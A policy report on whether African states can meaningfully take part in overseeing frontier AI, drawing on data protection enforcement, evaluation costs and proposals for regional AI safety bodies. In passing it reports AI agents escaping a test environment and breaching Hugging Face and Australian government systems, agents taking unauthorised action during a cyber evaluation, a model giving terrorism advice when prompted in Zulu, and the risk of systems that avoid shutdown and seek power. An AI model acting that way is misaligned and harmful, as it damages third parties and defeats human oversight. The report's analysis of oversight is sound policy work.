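# Can African states take part in overseeing frontier AI? The evidence from data protection enforcement

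## What frontier AI oversight asks of a government

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Overseeing it involves setting rules for these models, testing them, receiving and investigating incident reports, and enforcing the rules. Governments began to build public bodies for this work only in 2023, and most of those bodies belong to wealthy states. *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* (Segun, Adams and colleagues, 2025) argues that the 55 member states of the African Union (AU) have so far had little influence over this work. AI oversight is too new for its own record to show whether they could take a meaningful part, one that can change decisions, tests or enforcement.

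Data protection has a longer record. Most African states now have a law on how organisations may collect and use personal data. Of the digital regimes that African states have adopted this widely, data protection is the closest to AI oversight, because its regulators also need staff who understand technical systems and deal with many companies headquartered abroad. In March 2026 officials from 12 African countries met in Nairobi to compare their experience with AI policy. OECD's *AI governance in Africa*, which draws on that workshop, counts data protection law among the foundations on which most African countries could build AI oversight, but adds that existing regulators still have limited technical capacity to assess risks specific to AI.

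A regulator that cannot get a foreign company to answer questions about personal data is unlikely to get it to hand over a model for inspection. Success in data protection enforcement is a less reliable guide to AI oversight. It shows that a regulator can investigate and enforce its orders, which are important abilities, but not that it can test a frontier model.

### Who builds the models

As of December 2026, a few American companies, mainly Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, build the strongest models, and Chinese developers are some way behind. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) and its American counterpart jointly tested the hacking ability of Kimi K3, a leading Chinese model, and AISI reported that it trailed the leading American models.

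The strongest models do not always reach the public. In April 2026 Anthropic announced a model, Mythos, but withheld it from the public because it feared the model could find and exploit security flaws in networks around the world. According to The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), AISI was the only government body outside the United States to get access for safety testing. AISI has no regulatory power, so that access depended on Anthropic's agreement.

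No African state has a developer of this rank within its jurisdiction. *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation?* (Iluobe and Selvan, 2026) describes the continent as largely a consumer of frontier systems rather than a producer. Some African governments do develop models for local needs. Egypt uses Karnak, an Arabic-language model, in its public administration, and Nigeria is developing Atlas for its three major languages and Nigerian-accented English. According to the OECD, Nigeria accepts that training at frontier scale often costs too much to be a sensible use of public money.

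### The bodies that do the work

A data protection authority is the public body that enforces a country's law on personal data. It takes complaints, investigates organisations and, where the law allows, orders changes and imposes fines. An AI safety institute is a government-backed body that evaluates advanced AI models; some governments now call theirs a security institute. It relies on technical knowledge and may have no power to impose penalties.

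Ten such bodies form an international network, founded in November 2024. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) lists the members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya (the only African member), Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. In late 2025 the network dropped "AI Safety Institutes" from its name and became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Britain became its coordinator at the same time, according to the British government's press release, *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. Members test models together and try to agree on methods. Their first guidance document, completed in July 2026, gives outside evaluators non-binding advice on choosing benchmarks, making results comparable and drawing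 out everything a model can do, and no company has to follow it.

The AU can adopt treaties and strategies, but it relies on its members to carry them out. Its treaties bind only the states that ratify them, and its 2024 Continental AI Strategy is not binding. According to Segun and colleagues, the strategy's success depends on whether member states are willing and able to turn its principles into policies and enforceable rules. By contrast, the European Union's executive, the European Commission, can itself fine an AI company.

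### Five tasks and their costs

Oversight divides into five tasks, and a government that is well equipped for one may be badly equipped for the next.

| Task | Staff | Legal power | Access | Computing power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-making | Lawyers and policy staff with technical advice | Authority to make binding rules, and a hold on the company through its territory or its market | Reliable information on what models can do | Little |
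| Model evaluation | Engineers and researchers; experts in languages and in particular dangers | None, if the developer consents | The ability to query the model; for some tests, its internal workings | Modest to very large |
| Incident handling | Investigators and cyber security staff | A duty on companies to report; a right to inspect | Logs, and the model involved | Modest, but more to reproduce a failure |
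| Enforcement | Investigators and litigators | Powers to demand documents, order changes and impose fines | Documents, the model, sometimes source code | Little, unless the regulator runs its own tests |
| Negotiation | Diplomats with technical advisers | A mandate to commit the state | A seat, and evidence from tests | None |

Rule-making is on paper the cheapest of these for a national government, but it is hard to make the rules reach frontier developers. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes the main approach to domestic regulation, which imposes extra duties on developers once the computing power used to train a model passes a threshold. The developer must notify the government before a large training run, inform it about physical and cyber security, report large data centres and large foreign cloud computing jobs, and share the results of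 safety tests. All of this depends on the training happening on the government's territory or the company having its headquarters there.

A government with no frontier AI developer in its country needs another source of leverage, most obviously access to its market. The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* reports that since 2 August 2026 the European Union's enforcement powers have covered any company that offers a general-purpose model there, wherever its headquarters are. Data protection laws often apply to foreign companies on a similar principle. The OECD identifies taxes on companies' local revenue and conditions for market entry as two partial ways for African governments to influence systems developed abroad. How well market conditions work depends on how much a company wants to stay in that market.

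Evaluation requires the most money and skill. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) lists the requirements: computing power, access to the model, test data, tools for running and scoring the tests, and the funding and agreements that keep all of these available over time. Britain's AISI has £360 million in public funding and, according to its parent ministry, DSIT, over 100 technical staff, who have tested more than 30 of the most advanced models. It pays staff below the senior leadership up to £145,000 a year, but The New York Times still describes recruitment as a challenge, since many of its staff turned down far larger pay packages at AI companies.

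Low-budget tests can be falsely reassuring, because a model that fails a task on a small computing budget may succeed on a larger one. *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (MLex, 2026) reports AISI's warning that such tests can understate cyber risks and that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive". Testing also carries risks of its own. AISI disclosed that during one routine cyber evaluation, AI agents took sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations. A new institute would therefore have to budget for containment as well.

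Money isn't the whole story, though. The United States, home to the leading developers, gives its own testing centre $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the British institute's annual budget. In November 2026 the centre had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). And a tester who lacks one resource can sometimes make up for it with another. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, simulated auditors with varying amounts of model access, data (the number of queries they could make) and computing power, and measured how well they did on three jobs:

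- When the job was to estimate how differently a model treats two groups of people, data and computing power mattered more than access.
- When the auditor had to detect whether a developer had swapped in a false answer, access to the model's internal workings was decisive.
- When the auditor had to tell whether a language model was lying, a first layer of internal access made the crucial difference, and more data and computing power helped modestly.

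This is encouraging for a regulator with little access if it is worried about discrimination, but discouraging if it suspects the developer of cheating. The evidence also comes from the laboratory. For the first two jobs, the researchers used small models they had trained themselves, and the trade-offs may differ in a real audit of a frontier system. France's evaluation institute has published advice for evaluators with limited resources. It recommends first working out which decision a test should inform, then starting with light tests and going deeper only where those find something.

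Incident handling depends on someone being required to disclose what happened. In July 2026 AI agents running on OpenAI models escaped a testing environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, an American AI development platform. According to Goyal and colleagues, in the only outside investigation, three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices on seven questions agreed in advance. They could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report. California's law on frontier developers, SB 53, did not require OpenAI to report the breach, because its definition of a critical safety incident centres on death, bodily injury and catastrophic risk from a model's behaviour outside an evaluation. OpenAI agents also breached Australian government websites, so a model can harm a state that has no authority over it. If outside investigators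 had such limited access in the developer's home country, a government elsewhere should expect less, unless its law or its market gives it leverage over the company.

The European Union has gone furthest in enforcement. Its AI Office, part of the European Commission, can demand documents from developers and evaluate their models, with access to source code if needed. It can also order changes to a model or its withdrawal from the market. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) gives the maximum fine as 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can also fine a developer just for refusing information or access. This matters because a regulator without that power has to rely on what the company chooses to disclose.

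The AI Office has few staff to exercise these powers. It employs 145 people, of whom 34 work on regulation and compliance and 38 on AI safety, according to Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*. The Commission has asked for 38 more. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (2026) gives its top rating for authority only to an oversight body with statutory independence, broad investigative powers and direct enforcement powers, and it rates funding and expertise separately. Separate ratings are useful because the AI Office has strong legal powers but few staff, while AISI has the experts but no regulatory power. Christoph notes that critics have also described some of Europe's national data protection authorities as underfunded and uneven in their enforcement, so weak enforcement in an African state is not by itself evidence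 of a peculiarly African problem.

Negotiation requires only people who can follow a technical subject for years and a government willing to back them, not computing power. It matters most for dangers that no single state can eliminate through regulation. Iluobe and Selvan include among these the concentration of AI-enabled power in a few states or companies and advanced systems that pursue goals at odds with human welfare. However, a delegation without its own test results or incident reports has to rely on other people's evidence.

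### Four steps of participation

A government can be present at every one of these tasks without changing anything. The scale below helps distinguish presence from influence. It was created for this report to judge the African cases, and no treaty or institution uses it.

1. Attending: the state has a seat, receives the papers and may speak, but the outcome would probably be the same without it.
2. Contributing: the state supplies something that others use, such as test questions, translations, data, incident reports or draft text, within a framework that others have set.
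3. Sharing in decisions: the state has a say over the framework itself, including what to test, what counts as harm, how to score the results, what to publish and which rule to adopt.
4. Acting independently: the state can carry out the task, and repeat it, with staff, legal powers, equipment and access that no outsider can withdraw at will.

Contributing counts as meaningful participation when it changes what others test or adopt, but attending does not. The two higher steps count by definition, and the line between them draws on Adan and colleagues' distinction between design authority and infrastructure authority. Design authority is the power to decide what an evaluation tests and how to score it. Infrastructure authority is control of the computing power, data, funding and model access on which the evaluation runs. A state can have considerable design authority without any infrastructure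 authority.

The scale applies to one task at a time, and wealthy states do not reach the top step on every task. AISI tests models under access agreements with the major developers, so even in evaluation it falls short of the fourth step. Canada wrote analyses for two languages in the network's joint tests, but there is no record that it ran a model in any of them, and it is unclear from the published documents whether that was its own choice. It would therefore be unfair to hold an African state to a standard of full independence that hardly any government meets.

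### Three views

People disagree about how far up this scale African states can get, and by what route. Some think governments should make basic regulation work, including data protection, before they spend scarce staff and money on frontier models. A second group thinks states learn oversight by doing it, so joining tests and talks early builds the capacity they lack. A third group thinks a lack of skill matters less than who controls the computers, the model access and the scoring. As long as others control these, they argue, African experts will keep contributing to decisions that others make.

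Much of this disagreement is about facts. Do investigators who have fined a company over personal data gain skills they can use with an advanced AI model? Can an African regulator make a foreign technology company obey? Does a state that takes part early in joint tests or international talks gain staff, equipment and authority? Would more money and training, offered on today's terms, change who decides what gets tested? And can states too small to do any of this alone do it together through the AU or a regional body?

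## The view that basic regulation must work first

A government that cannot yet enforce its data protection law, or bring electricity to all its citizens, has reason to hesitate before it takes on frontier AI. The case for waiting rests on four premises:

1. Oversight needs inspectors, money and leverage over the companies that build the models.
2. Many African data protection authorities lack these even for the work they already have.
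3. A new AI mandate would take scarce staff away from duties whose neglect has visible victims.
4. A state that joins international oversight without staff of its own takes part only symbolically.

If all four hold, such a state does better to get its basic regulation working and turn to frontier models later.

Nearly everyone agrees that oversight needs inspectors and money, but leverage is harder to get. Tech Policy Press' *Africa Is Writing AI Rules Faster Than the World Notices* describes Uganda, Kenya and Malawi as early and ambitious rule-makers with limited market weight. It identifies the constraint as limited enforcement reach and bargaining power, which better drafting would not fix.

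Evidence that data protection authorities fall short is also easy to find. Lesotho passed its data protection act in 2011 and has still not appointed the commission to enforce it. South Africa's Information Regulator, one of the best-resourced on the continent, reports that it cannot keep skilled staff. Both examples come from *Reassessing the role of data protection authorities in Africa* (2026) by Cenfri, a think tank that works on financial regulation.

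The premise about diverted staff has weaker evidence. Chowdhury and Das (2026), in *Developing countries are writing AI laws they cannot enforce*, draw on their years as civil servants in Bangladesh, where new regulators are first staffed by officials on loan from other ministries. A planned data governance authority there will probably open with a dozen such officials, most with no background in machine learning. An account of an African data protection authority losing investigators to an AI office would be stronger evidence. Chowdhury and Das do show that new AI mandates in Africa tend to come without funding. Rwanda's AI policy needs an estimated $76.5 million over five years, and by 2023 the government had raised $1.2 million. The Responsible AI Offices that Rwanda and Ghana promised were still not operating in April 2026.

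On symbolic participation, Liz Orembo of the policy institute Research ICT Africa argues in *Why the Global AI Safety Agenda Cannot See African Harms* (2026) that the same safety measure can work in one country and fail in another. A transparency report, she writes, is useful where courts, regulators and the press can act on what it discloses, but may do nothing where they cannot. Chowdhury and Das think an unenforced law can be worse than no law, because it leads citizens to believe they are protected.

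### Electricity first

Some people would put development ahead of AI altogether. At a CNN event in London in November 2025, the Nigerian banker and philanthropist Tony Elumelu said that "Africa should not even talk about AI" while the continent lacks ordinary electricity. The line, from the Tony Elumelu Foundation's *Our Founder, Tony O. Elumelu CFR's Full Remarks on CNN's Global Perspective*, is now a standard quotation for this position, but it represents his views poorly. He was appealing for investment in infrastructure, and a month earlier in Washington he had told journalists that Africa must be represented where AI rules are developed, according to TheCable's *Elumelu to African leaders*.

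The electricity shortage he had in mind affected almost 600 million Africans, 43 percent of the population, in 2025, according to International Energy Agency figures in Global Voices' *A lack of electricity and internet access hinders AI adoption* (2026). South Africa, Ghana and Kenya are much better supplied than many of their neighbours.

Electricity has a stronger claim on public money than AI oversight does, but the two barely compete. The Institute for Security Studies' *Infrastructure a must to boost Africa’s artificial intelligence sovereignty* puts the cost of closing Africa's energy gap at $64 billion a year by 2030. The Lawyers Hub, a digital policy organisation in Nairobi, has proposed a continental fund for AI governance of $200 million over five years, as iAfrica (2026) reports. That is $40 million a year, or about 0.06% of the annual energy cost. The two also need different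 staff, since the people data protection authorities are failing to hire are not grid engineers.

In December 2025, Kgothatso Meka, the founder of Tiego Capital, made a more careful argument about infrastructure in *Africa Is Not Ready for the AI Era*. Meka writes that only about 40 percent of Africans are online, many public records are still on paper, and the continent has less than 2 percent of the world's data centre capacity. Speakers at a G20 event had celebrated Africa's rise from 80 to 2,000 GPUs, the chips that run AI models, but Meka points out that Meta alone deployed roughly 350,000 in 2024. The essay then describes six layers a country needs in order to control its own AI, starting with energy and ending with skilled people, including regulators.

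Osman Siddiqi, who runs the company Acclimate, replied in *Africa's Ambitious Machines* that treating these layers as preconditions would mean waiting years or decades. This is a little unfair to Meka, who wrote that progress "need not be strictly sequential" and suggested renting foreign computing power in the meantime. One of Siddiqi's examples, an AI credit-scoring system, already reaches more than 350,000 small farmers in Kenya and Zambia. A regulator that waited for universal electricity would leave them with no one to complain to if the system wrongly refused them a loan.

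### Repair the regulators that exist

The sequencing version of this view accepts that AI is already in use and focuses on what countries should do first. Mark-Alexandre Doumba, Gabon's minister for the digital economy, makes the fullest case for it in Brookings' *Why Africa should sequence, not rush into AI* (2026). He warns of "premature automation", in which a country adopts AI before it has the digital records, institutions and jobs to benefit from it. Nearly 12 million Africans enter the job market each year, but only about 3 million formal jobs are available to them, so automating call centres or back offices too early could do lasting damage. In a second essay, *Developing economies should not rush AI automation* (2026), Doumba describes automated welfare systems that excluded eligible people because the registries they relied on were incomplete.

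Doumba calls frontier risks important but considers the poor fit between AI and weak institutions more immediate for most countries. He wants to slow the adoption of AI and put rules in place early, an order he sums up as "governance precedes diffusion". His argument therefore supports working on domestic safeguards before frontier models, but it does not support delaying governance in general.

In Stuff's *AI regulation in Africa* (2026), technology law scholars Yilma and Mutung'u ask whether the continent needs more digital law while much of its existing digital law goes unenforced. They want AI legislation once governments have worked out what AI is doing in their own countries. Until then, they want governments to seriously consider a moratorium on high-risk systems in areas such as healthcare, though someone would still have to check that hospitals complied.

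Cenfri has a practical proposal for authorities that are short of staff. Most African states have copied the European model, in which a single law covers every sector and a single authority enforces it. Financial regulators often handled data questions before these laws existed, and they still have the expertise. Cenfri suggests three ways to use it:

- Sectoral regulators could write and enforce detailed rules under the data protection authority's supervision.
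- Governments could give them more independence to interpret the national law.
- They could help the authority write guidelines that apply the general law to their sector.

Cenfri's main African precedent is weaker than its proposal. South Africa's Information Regulator has issued codes of conduct for banks and credit bureaus, but the industry bodies drafted them. This shows companies can do some of a regulator's drafting, which has both benefits and drawbacks. Britain's financial and data protection regulators are closer to what Cenfri proposes, because they have formal agreements to share information and divide up their work.

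*The EU AI Act Beyond Europe* (2026) reaches a compatible conclusion about South Africa, Nigeria, Kenya and Egypt. These countries already have privacy, finance, cyber security and consumer protection rules that bear on AI, and their main task is to connect AI questions to those rules. In Kenya, for example, the central bank and the data protection authority both help supervise AI-based lending. Even Segun and colleagues, who want African governments to do more about AI safety, treat existing data protection and cyber security laws as a starting point.

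Sectoral regulators also have leverage that a new AI office would lack. A central bank can threaten a lender's licence wherever the lender's AI model comes from. But it has no such power over the model's foreign developer, and a bank examiner cannot determine whether a model can break into computer networks or deceive its testers. Cenfri's proposal concerns data governance and was not meant to solve that problem. It could free some staff at the data protection authority, but frontier evaluation would still need people whom neither the authority nor the sectoral regulators employ.

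### Regulating what others own

The Institute for Security Studies, an African think tank, raises a separate worry, prompted by an April 2026 meeting of the AU's Peace and Security Council on AI, that "Africa risks regulating AI it doesn't own, from infrastructure it cannot build." The institute says large language models need tens to hundreds of megawatts each, which Africa's power supply cannot reliably provide. The continent generates 3 percent of the world's electricity, and South Africa and North Africa account for 65 percent of that. Countries and companies that host the infrastructure could use their control over it for political ends.

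This is a good argument about sovereignty, which the institute defines as the ability to develop, host, regulate and use AI without relying too heavily on outsiders, but it is less convincing about oversight alone. The European Union regulates American models, and Britain's AISI tests models that it neither built nor owns. Querying a model over the internet takes a state far less electricity than running one. The advantage of ownership would be that an African state's courts could reach the company, so the warning depends on the premise about leverage.

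### Is AI safety a luxury good?

Economists call something a luxury good when people spend a larger share of their income on it as they get richer. If safety from AI is one, poor countries are right to leave it until later.

The idea has a respectable basis in growth theory. Suppose a year of life at consumption c gives a person well-being u(c), and extra consumption that year adds well-being at the rate u′(c). The person would then give up roughly u(c)/u′(c) in consumption for one more such year. As people get richer, u(c) rises and u′(c) falls. On common assumptions the ratio grows faster than c, so someone whose income doubles will pay more than twice as much for the same protection against death. *Life and Growth* (Jones 2016) shows that a society with such preferences may come to value safety over further growth. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner 2025) applies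 similar reasoning to technologies that could end civilisation.

The economist Wim Naudé applied the argument to Africa in a newspaper essay, *Longtermism* (2022). He cited a 1995 growth model in which existential risk is a concern of rich countries, and urged African governments to ignore the hype about AI and deal with poverty and inequality.

But these models show only that a poor country should spend less on safety, so cheap protection can still be worth buying. The planner in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model also decides how much to spend on safety for everyone at risk, which no African government can do. Economic growth would make such a government more willing to pay for safety, but in the meantime it would remain exposed to AI models that American and Chinese companies build on their own schedule.

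Iluobe and Selvan grant that the luxury argument has some merit for governments short of hospitals and schools, but object that the harms are not distant. Altered audio clips and social media bots helped amplify ethnic tension during Kenya's 2022 elections, and OpenAI has documented attempts to use AI to influence a presidential election in Ghana. The second objection is that the trade-off between safety and development is partly political, since large technology companies help decide what governments prioritise. For example, Chowdhury and Das report that Google committed $2.1 million to developing Nigeria's AI strategy, and that a Google report recommending cloud computing guided the strategy. Ugwumba (2026), a competition law scholar, argues that governance frameworks organised around "development" invite this influence, because companies end up co-writing the rules they must follow.

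Iluobe and Selvan add that choices about infrastructure and standards become hard to reverse, so governments that put off dealing with the longer-term risks will have fewer options later.

The argument that AI is already causing harm answers the claim that AI safety can wait for prosperity. It is much weaker against the view that basic regulation must work first, because people who hold that view agree that the harms are here and want to repair existing regulators for that reason. Iluobe and Selvan think domestic regulation can partly manage disinformation, bias and surveillance, and they concede that these harms have identifiable victims, while the concentration of power and the loss of human oversight are more diffuse. A minister could read their essay and reasonably decide to give the data protection authority ten more investigators. The breach of Australian government websites by OpenAI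 agents is stronger evidence against putting basic regulation first, because it harmed a state whose well-established regulators were not enough to prevent it.

The argument about irreversible choices has more force, but early action can also limit a government's later choices. From about 2016, African states copied Europe's data protection rules, and a protocol to the continental free trade agreement now obliges states to keep a framework of that type. Cenfri notes that the European Commission has since proposed reforms to the European rules. This is a reason to be wary of adopting AI laws early, but it doesn't count against joining talks on rules that are still undecided, which takes only a few people.

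Supporters of sequencing also rarely explain when basic regulation works well enough to move on. The New Times' *The Global South can't afford to sit out the AI debate* calls this an "undefined threshold of readiness". A strict threshold would disqualify most countries, even in the European Union, where only eight of 27 members had formally designated bodies to enforce the bloc's AI law by the August 2025 deadline, according to Chowdhury and Das. They want the foundations first, including one well-funded regulator and training for civil servants, but still insist that developing countries should not wait.

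African states should spend scarce staff and money on basic regulation first. Lesotho, for example, should appoint its data protection commission before it considers a model-testing laboratory. But a country does not have to finish building basic regulation before it starts to take part in overseeing frontier AI. The argument for waiting is weakest for countries such as Kenya and South Africa, whose regulators already function to some degree.

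### What would refute the view

The premise about diverted staff is the easiest to check. If an authority took on AI work and still resolved as many ordinary complaints as before, the premise would be wrong for that country. It would also be wrong if the people doing the AI work came from universities or outside funders and had never been available to the authority. A fall in completed investigations after the best staff moved to an AI office would support it.

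The claim that thinly staffed states take part only symbolically would be wrong if one of them changed what an international test measured or what a negotiated text required. If an authority with few staff made a large foreign company change its conduct, that would cast doubt on the assumption that states need capacity before they can have leverage. Evidence that early participation brought in staff, money or legal powers that the country then used for basic regulation would weaken this view most, because waiting would then delay the improvements in basic regulation that are supposed to come first.

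## The view that taking part early builds capacity

The countries that now run AI safety institutes learned to test frontier models by testing them, and supporters of early participation think African states can do the same. They see taking part as the best way to train staff, which a state gives up if it waits until its staff are trained.

They also want African states to join before others settle the rules. The international network of AI safety institutes has just begun to issue guidance, and in July 2026 UN member states met in Geneva for the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance. *Towards a Fourth Digital Empire?* (Spiniello, 2026) presents that meeting as an attempt to widen a discussion that countries with less AI capacity have had little power to shape.

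National rules may also come too late to help. *Why Global South Countries Need to Care About Highly Capable AI* (Abungu, Iradukunda and colleagues, 2024) argues that one government can do little about a model that people use over the internet. Users can get around a block with a virtual private network, which disguises their location, and the data centres that run the model may be abroad. Abungu and colleagues admit that regulators in the global South are short of AI expertise and money. They see that shortage as a reason to influence the models while companies are still developing them, whereas people who want basic regulation first see it as a reason to wait. Their recommendations, none of which requires a testing laboratory, are expert study groups on the most advanced systems, policies that address those systems specifically, and coalitions to put pressure on AI companies and Western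 governments.

Encode Justice (2025), an advocacy group, argues that wider participation in AI oversight leaves companies fewer regulatory gaps to exploit and makes international agreements more legitimate. If that is right, wealthy countries have their own reasons to want African states involved and to help pay for their participation.

### Why the harms may fall harder on Africa

By "highly capable AI", Abungu and colleagues mean systems that do economically valuable work at least as well as people, probably with little supervision. In December 2024 they expected the leading models to reach this level in five to ten years. The July 2026 breach of Hugging Face makes that estimate look slow for at least some of the abilities they had in mind. They describe six harms:

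| Harm | How AI could cause it | Why it could be worse in the global South |
|---|---|---|
| Economic decline | Companies automate work they had sent abroad and bring it home; robots later replace low-skilled manual workers | Cheap labour is these countries' main advantage in trade, and most of the gains go to countries that build AI |
| Deadlier conflict | Autonomous weapons make wars less costly to start, let small groups mount large attacks and can escalate fighting by mistake | Many countries already have armed conflicts, and foreign backers or smugglers can supply the weapons |
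| Lasting authoritarianism | AI makes surveillance and censorship cheap, and automated weapons are less likely than soldiers to disobey | Courts, regulators and civil society are often too weak to resist |
| Manipulation | Assistants that hold a user's personal details and converse naturally can win trust, which makes their suggestions more persuasive | People report more trust in AI, and levels of education are lower |
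| Cultural subordination | Training data and human feedback build Western values into systems that people use everywhere | Training data contain much less from these cultures |
| Mass death | A system pursues goals its developers did not intend, avoids shutdown and seeks power | The authors identify no greater exposure, but think it especially unjust if countries that benefit least suffer the deaths |

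The economic harm has the clearest mechanism. Segun and colleagues cite an industry estimate that Kenya has almost two million digital workers, and they say outsourcing contributes about $200 million to Ghana's economy. They also report that a chatbot at MTN, an African telecoms company, has already affected how many call centre staff the company employs.

The evidence on manipulation is weaker. One of the main studies behind the claim about trust singles out Brazil, China, India and South Africa. Only one of these is African, and Abungu and colleagues exclude China from their definition of the global South. The risk of conflict also varies widely within Africa and is far lower in Botswana than in the Democratic Republic of Congo.

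Wiaterek, Abungu and Okolo (2025), in *Building regional capacity for AI safety and security in Africa*, make an argument specific to the continent. Language models work less well in African languages than in English, and they produce more false claims. Their safeguards are also easier to get around in languages with little training data. For example, OpenAI's GPT-4 gave advice on committing terrorism when prompted in Zulu. GPT-4 dates from 2023, and newer models may do better, but this kind of weakness is good evidence for African participation. Anyone with a translation tool can exploit it, wherever they live. Testers who speak the language are well placed to find it, so African states can offer help that foreign developers need.

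The three authors also expect AI to make criminals more effective, with the worst effects in the countries least prepared for it. They worry that competition will lead the countries ahead in AI to neglect safeguards.

Philip Thigo, the Kenyan president's special envoy on technology, disagrees about which risks deserve attention. At a panel at the New Delhi AI summit in February 2026, transcribed in Digital Watch's *Toward Collective Action* (2026), he called research on rogue models important but put the chance of such an outcome in Africa at practically nil. He wanted "existential risk" in Africa to mean threats to democracy and social harmony. Thigo is right that these threats are already visible, but distance from the developers offers little protection, as the breach of Australian government websites showed.

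Greater exposure to harm from AI gives African governments a reason to want oversight, but it doesn't show that their participation would reduce that harm. In some cases the government itself is the danger. Abungu and colleagues fear that rulers will use AI to entrench themselves, yet they rely on governments to carry out most of their recommendations. In a repressive state, an AI safety body would need independence from the government as much as technical skill.

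### A task force under the Africa AI Council

Wiaterek and colleagues address their proposal to the Africa AI Council. Smart Africa, an alliance of 40 African countries, initiated the Council, and a summit in Kigali endorsed it in April 2025. Wiaterek and colleagues prefer a regional body because other recommendations allow 12 to 24 months or more for building AI governance in a single country. They think a shared body could start sooner and use fewer resources.

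The Council would first convene a temporary working group of existing African AI safety experts. The group would advise the Council, develop a common African position on AI risks and represent the Council in international forums. The Council would host the group but leave it free to work with others.

A permanent task force would follow. It would check that models in use on the continent meet safety standards, and study how AI risks arise in particular countries so that governments can base their rules on evidence. It would also help states set up national units. Once those units could run their own evaluations, the task force would become a forum for sharing what they had learned.

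The paper leaves open which institution would host the task force, but suggests building on existing centres, including the Wits MIND Institute in South Africa and the ILINA Program, which Abungu coordinates. It names no budget or funder. Checking models against safety standards would also require some power over the companies that make them, which only the member states could supply. The Council may be poorly suited to this work, since the paper itself predicts that it will concentrate on innovation and avoid heavy regulation.

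### The five-point plan

In August 2025 Segun and colleagues published a broader plan. Wiaterek and Abungu are among its 25 authors, so it is not fully independent support for their earlier proposal. Three of its five points would create something new. The other two concern general policy. One would base AI rules on human rights and give affected communities a say, and the other would teach the public about AI through schools, free online courses and media campaigns.

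An African AI safety institute would test models that African developers build, research risks in the region and develop policy. It would form local teams for particular problems, such as disinformation, and argue for African priorities abroad. It would also aim to evaluate frontier models, for which it would need to secure advanced computing power. The proposal gives no location or cost for the institute, but the budget of Britain's shows how expensive a full-scale institute can be.

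Segun and colleagues propose an early warning system that would look for deepfakes and coordinated disinformation as they spread on social media, messaging services and radio. Test suites for more than 25 African languages would measure how accurately and fairly the system works in each language. The proposal does not say who would run the system, which is a serious omission. Segun and colleagues report activists' fears about facial recognition cameras in Uganda and Zimbabwe, and those governments could put a system that scans messages for inflammatory content to the same use.

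**An annual AU forum on AI safety and security** has the clearest host, because the AU Commission would lead it, with a mandate of at least ten years and every member state involved. The forum would publish a yearly report on risks and incidents, draft model regulations, and negotiate jointly with technology companies for better terms and stronger safeguards. The AU's Continental AI Strategy already calls for an annual conference on AI safety and security, so the proposal would extend an existing commitment.

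The plan would draw its funding from companies and non-profit organisations, but it gives no amounts. Other organisations have begun to announce similar plans. The ACTS AI Institute, for example, intends to set up expert groups on safety and hold a yearly meeting, according to ScienceAfrica's *ACTS Launches AI Institute to Lead Responsible Innovation*. When the New Delhi panel's moderator asked how African countries could cooperate better, Thigo answered that they should "stop competing".

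### Does joining build capacity?

The case for joining now depends on states building capacity by taking part. Wiaterek and colleagues argue that active members of the international network get information about risks that others would not volunteer. This is plausible, but they give no example. They also describe Africa as excluded from the network, although Kenya had taken part in its launch six months earlier, so they don't consider the one African case that could test their claim. Segun and colleagues discuss Kenya's membership and want the new institute to build on the "headway" it has made, but they don't say what Kenya gained.

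Segun and colleagues' own data suggest that Kenya was ahead before it joined the network. The data come from the Global Index on Responsible AI, which covers 41 African countries and records no activity on AI safety, accuracy and reliability in 30 of them. Kenya was the only country with evidence in all three of the index's categories, which are government frameworks, government actions and work outside government. Researchers collected this evidence between November 2021 and November 2023, at least a year before the network existed. States that already have some capacity may be more likely to join. Kenya's lead was also modest, since the framework that Segun and colleagues describe is a passage in a digital masterplan that calls for a future AI strategy.

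Thigo represented Kenya at the network's launch. Fifteen months later, in New Delhi, he said that the continent had AI strategies but not policies, and that it lacked the talent to carry them out. He also said that his public sector colleagues thought AI meant ChatGPT, and that African scientists could not evaluate models without access to them. He was describing the continent, not Kenya's own staff, and fifteen months is little time to build a public body. His account is still discouraging, because he was well placed to notice any gains.

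Funding is a more hopeful sign. After Segun and colleagues published their plan, the lead author's organisation and the University of Cape Town won a multi-year grant to set up an African Hub on AI Safety, Peace and Security, according to the Global Center on AI Governance's *Annual Report 2025/2026* (2026). The grant comes from Canada's International Development Research Centre and Britain's foreign ministry. However, both already funded the organisation's two main projects, and one of the plan's authors worked for the Canadian funder, so the grant may owe more to an existing relationship than to the plan. The grant also pays for researchers at a university and a think tank, so an African government gains only if it can draw on their work, and the funders could decide not to renew it.

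Countries outside the network have also started building AI institutions. Rwanda approved a national AI agency in June 2026, according to Whitehead (2026) in *Rwanda Approves National AI Agency*. In October, Eswatini's standards authority and a partner organisation, AICE Africa, launched a centre for AI safety and standards. allAfrica's *Eswatini, Aice Africa to Establish Ai Safety Centre* (2026) reports that the centre will begin with the authority's internal operations, that its testing laboratory is only a proposal, and that it cannot certify AI systems until it has validated methods and qualified staff. But in South Africa, also outside the network, the draft AI policy collapsed and the new draft has been delayed until March 2027, as Whitehead (2026) reports in *'We Didn't Interrogate the Bibliography'*.

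These cases show that a state can start building capacity without joining the network, but not that joining is useless. The best evidence that membership builds capacity would be a Kenyan public body with permanent staff, its own budget or an agreement for access to models, gained after November 2024 through the network's work. The claim would be weaker if, after several years, Kenya's part in the network still depended on an envoy and a few outside researchers, if the people it trained left for jobs abroad, or if similar countries outside the network built as much capacity in the same time.

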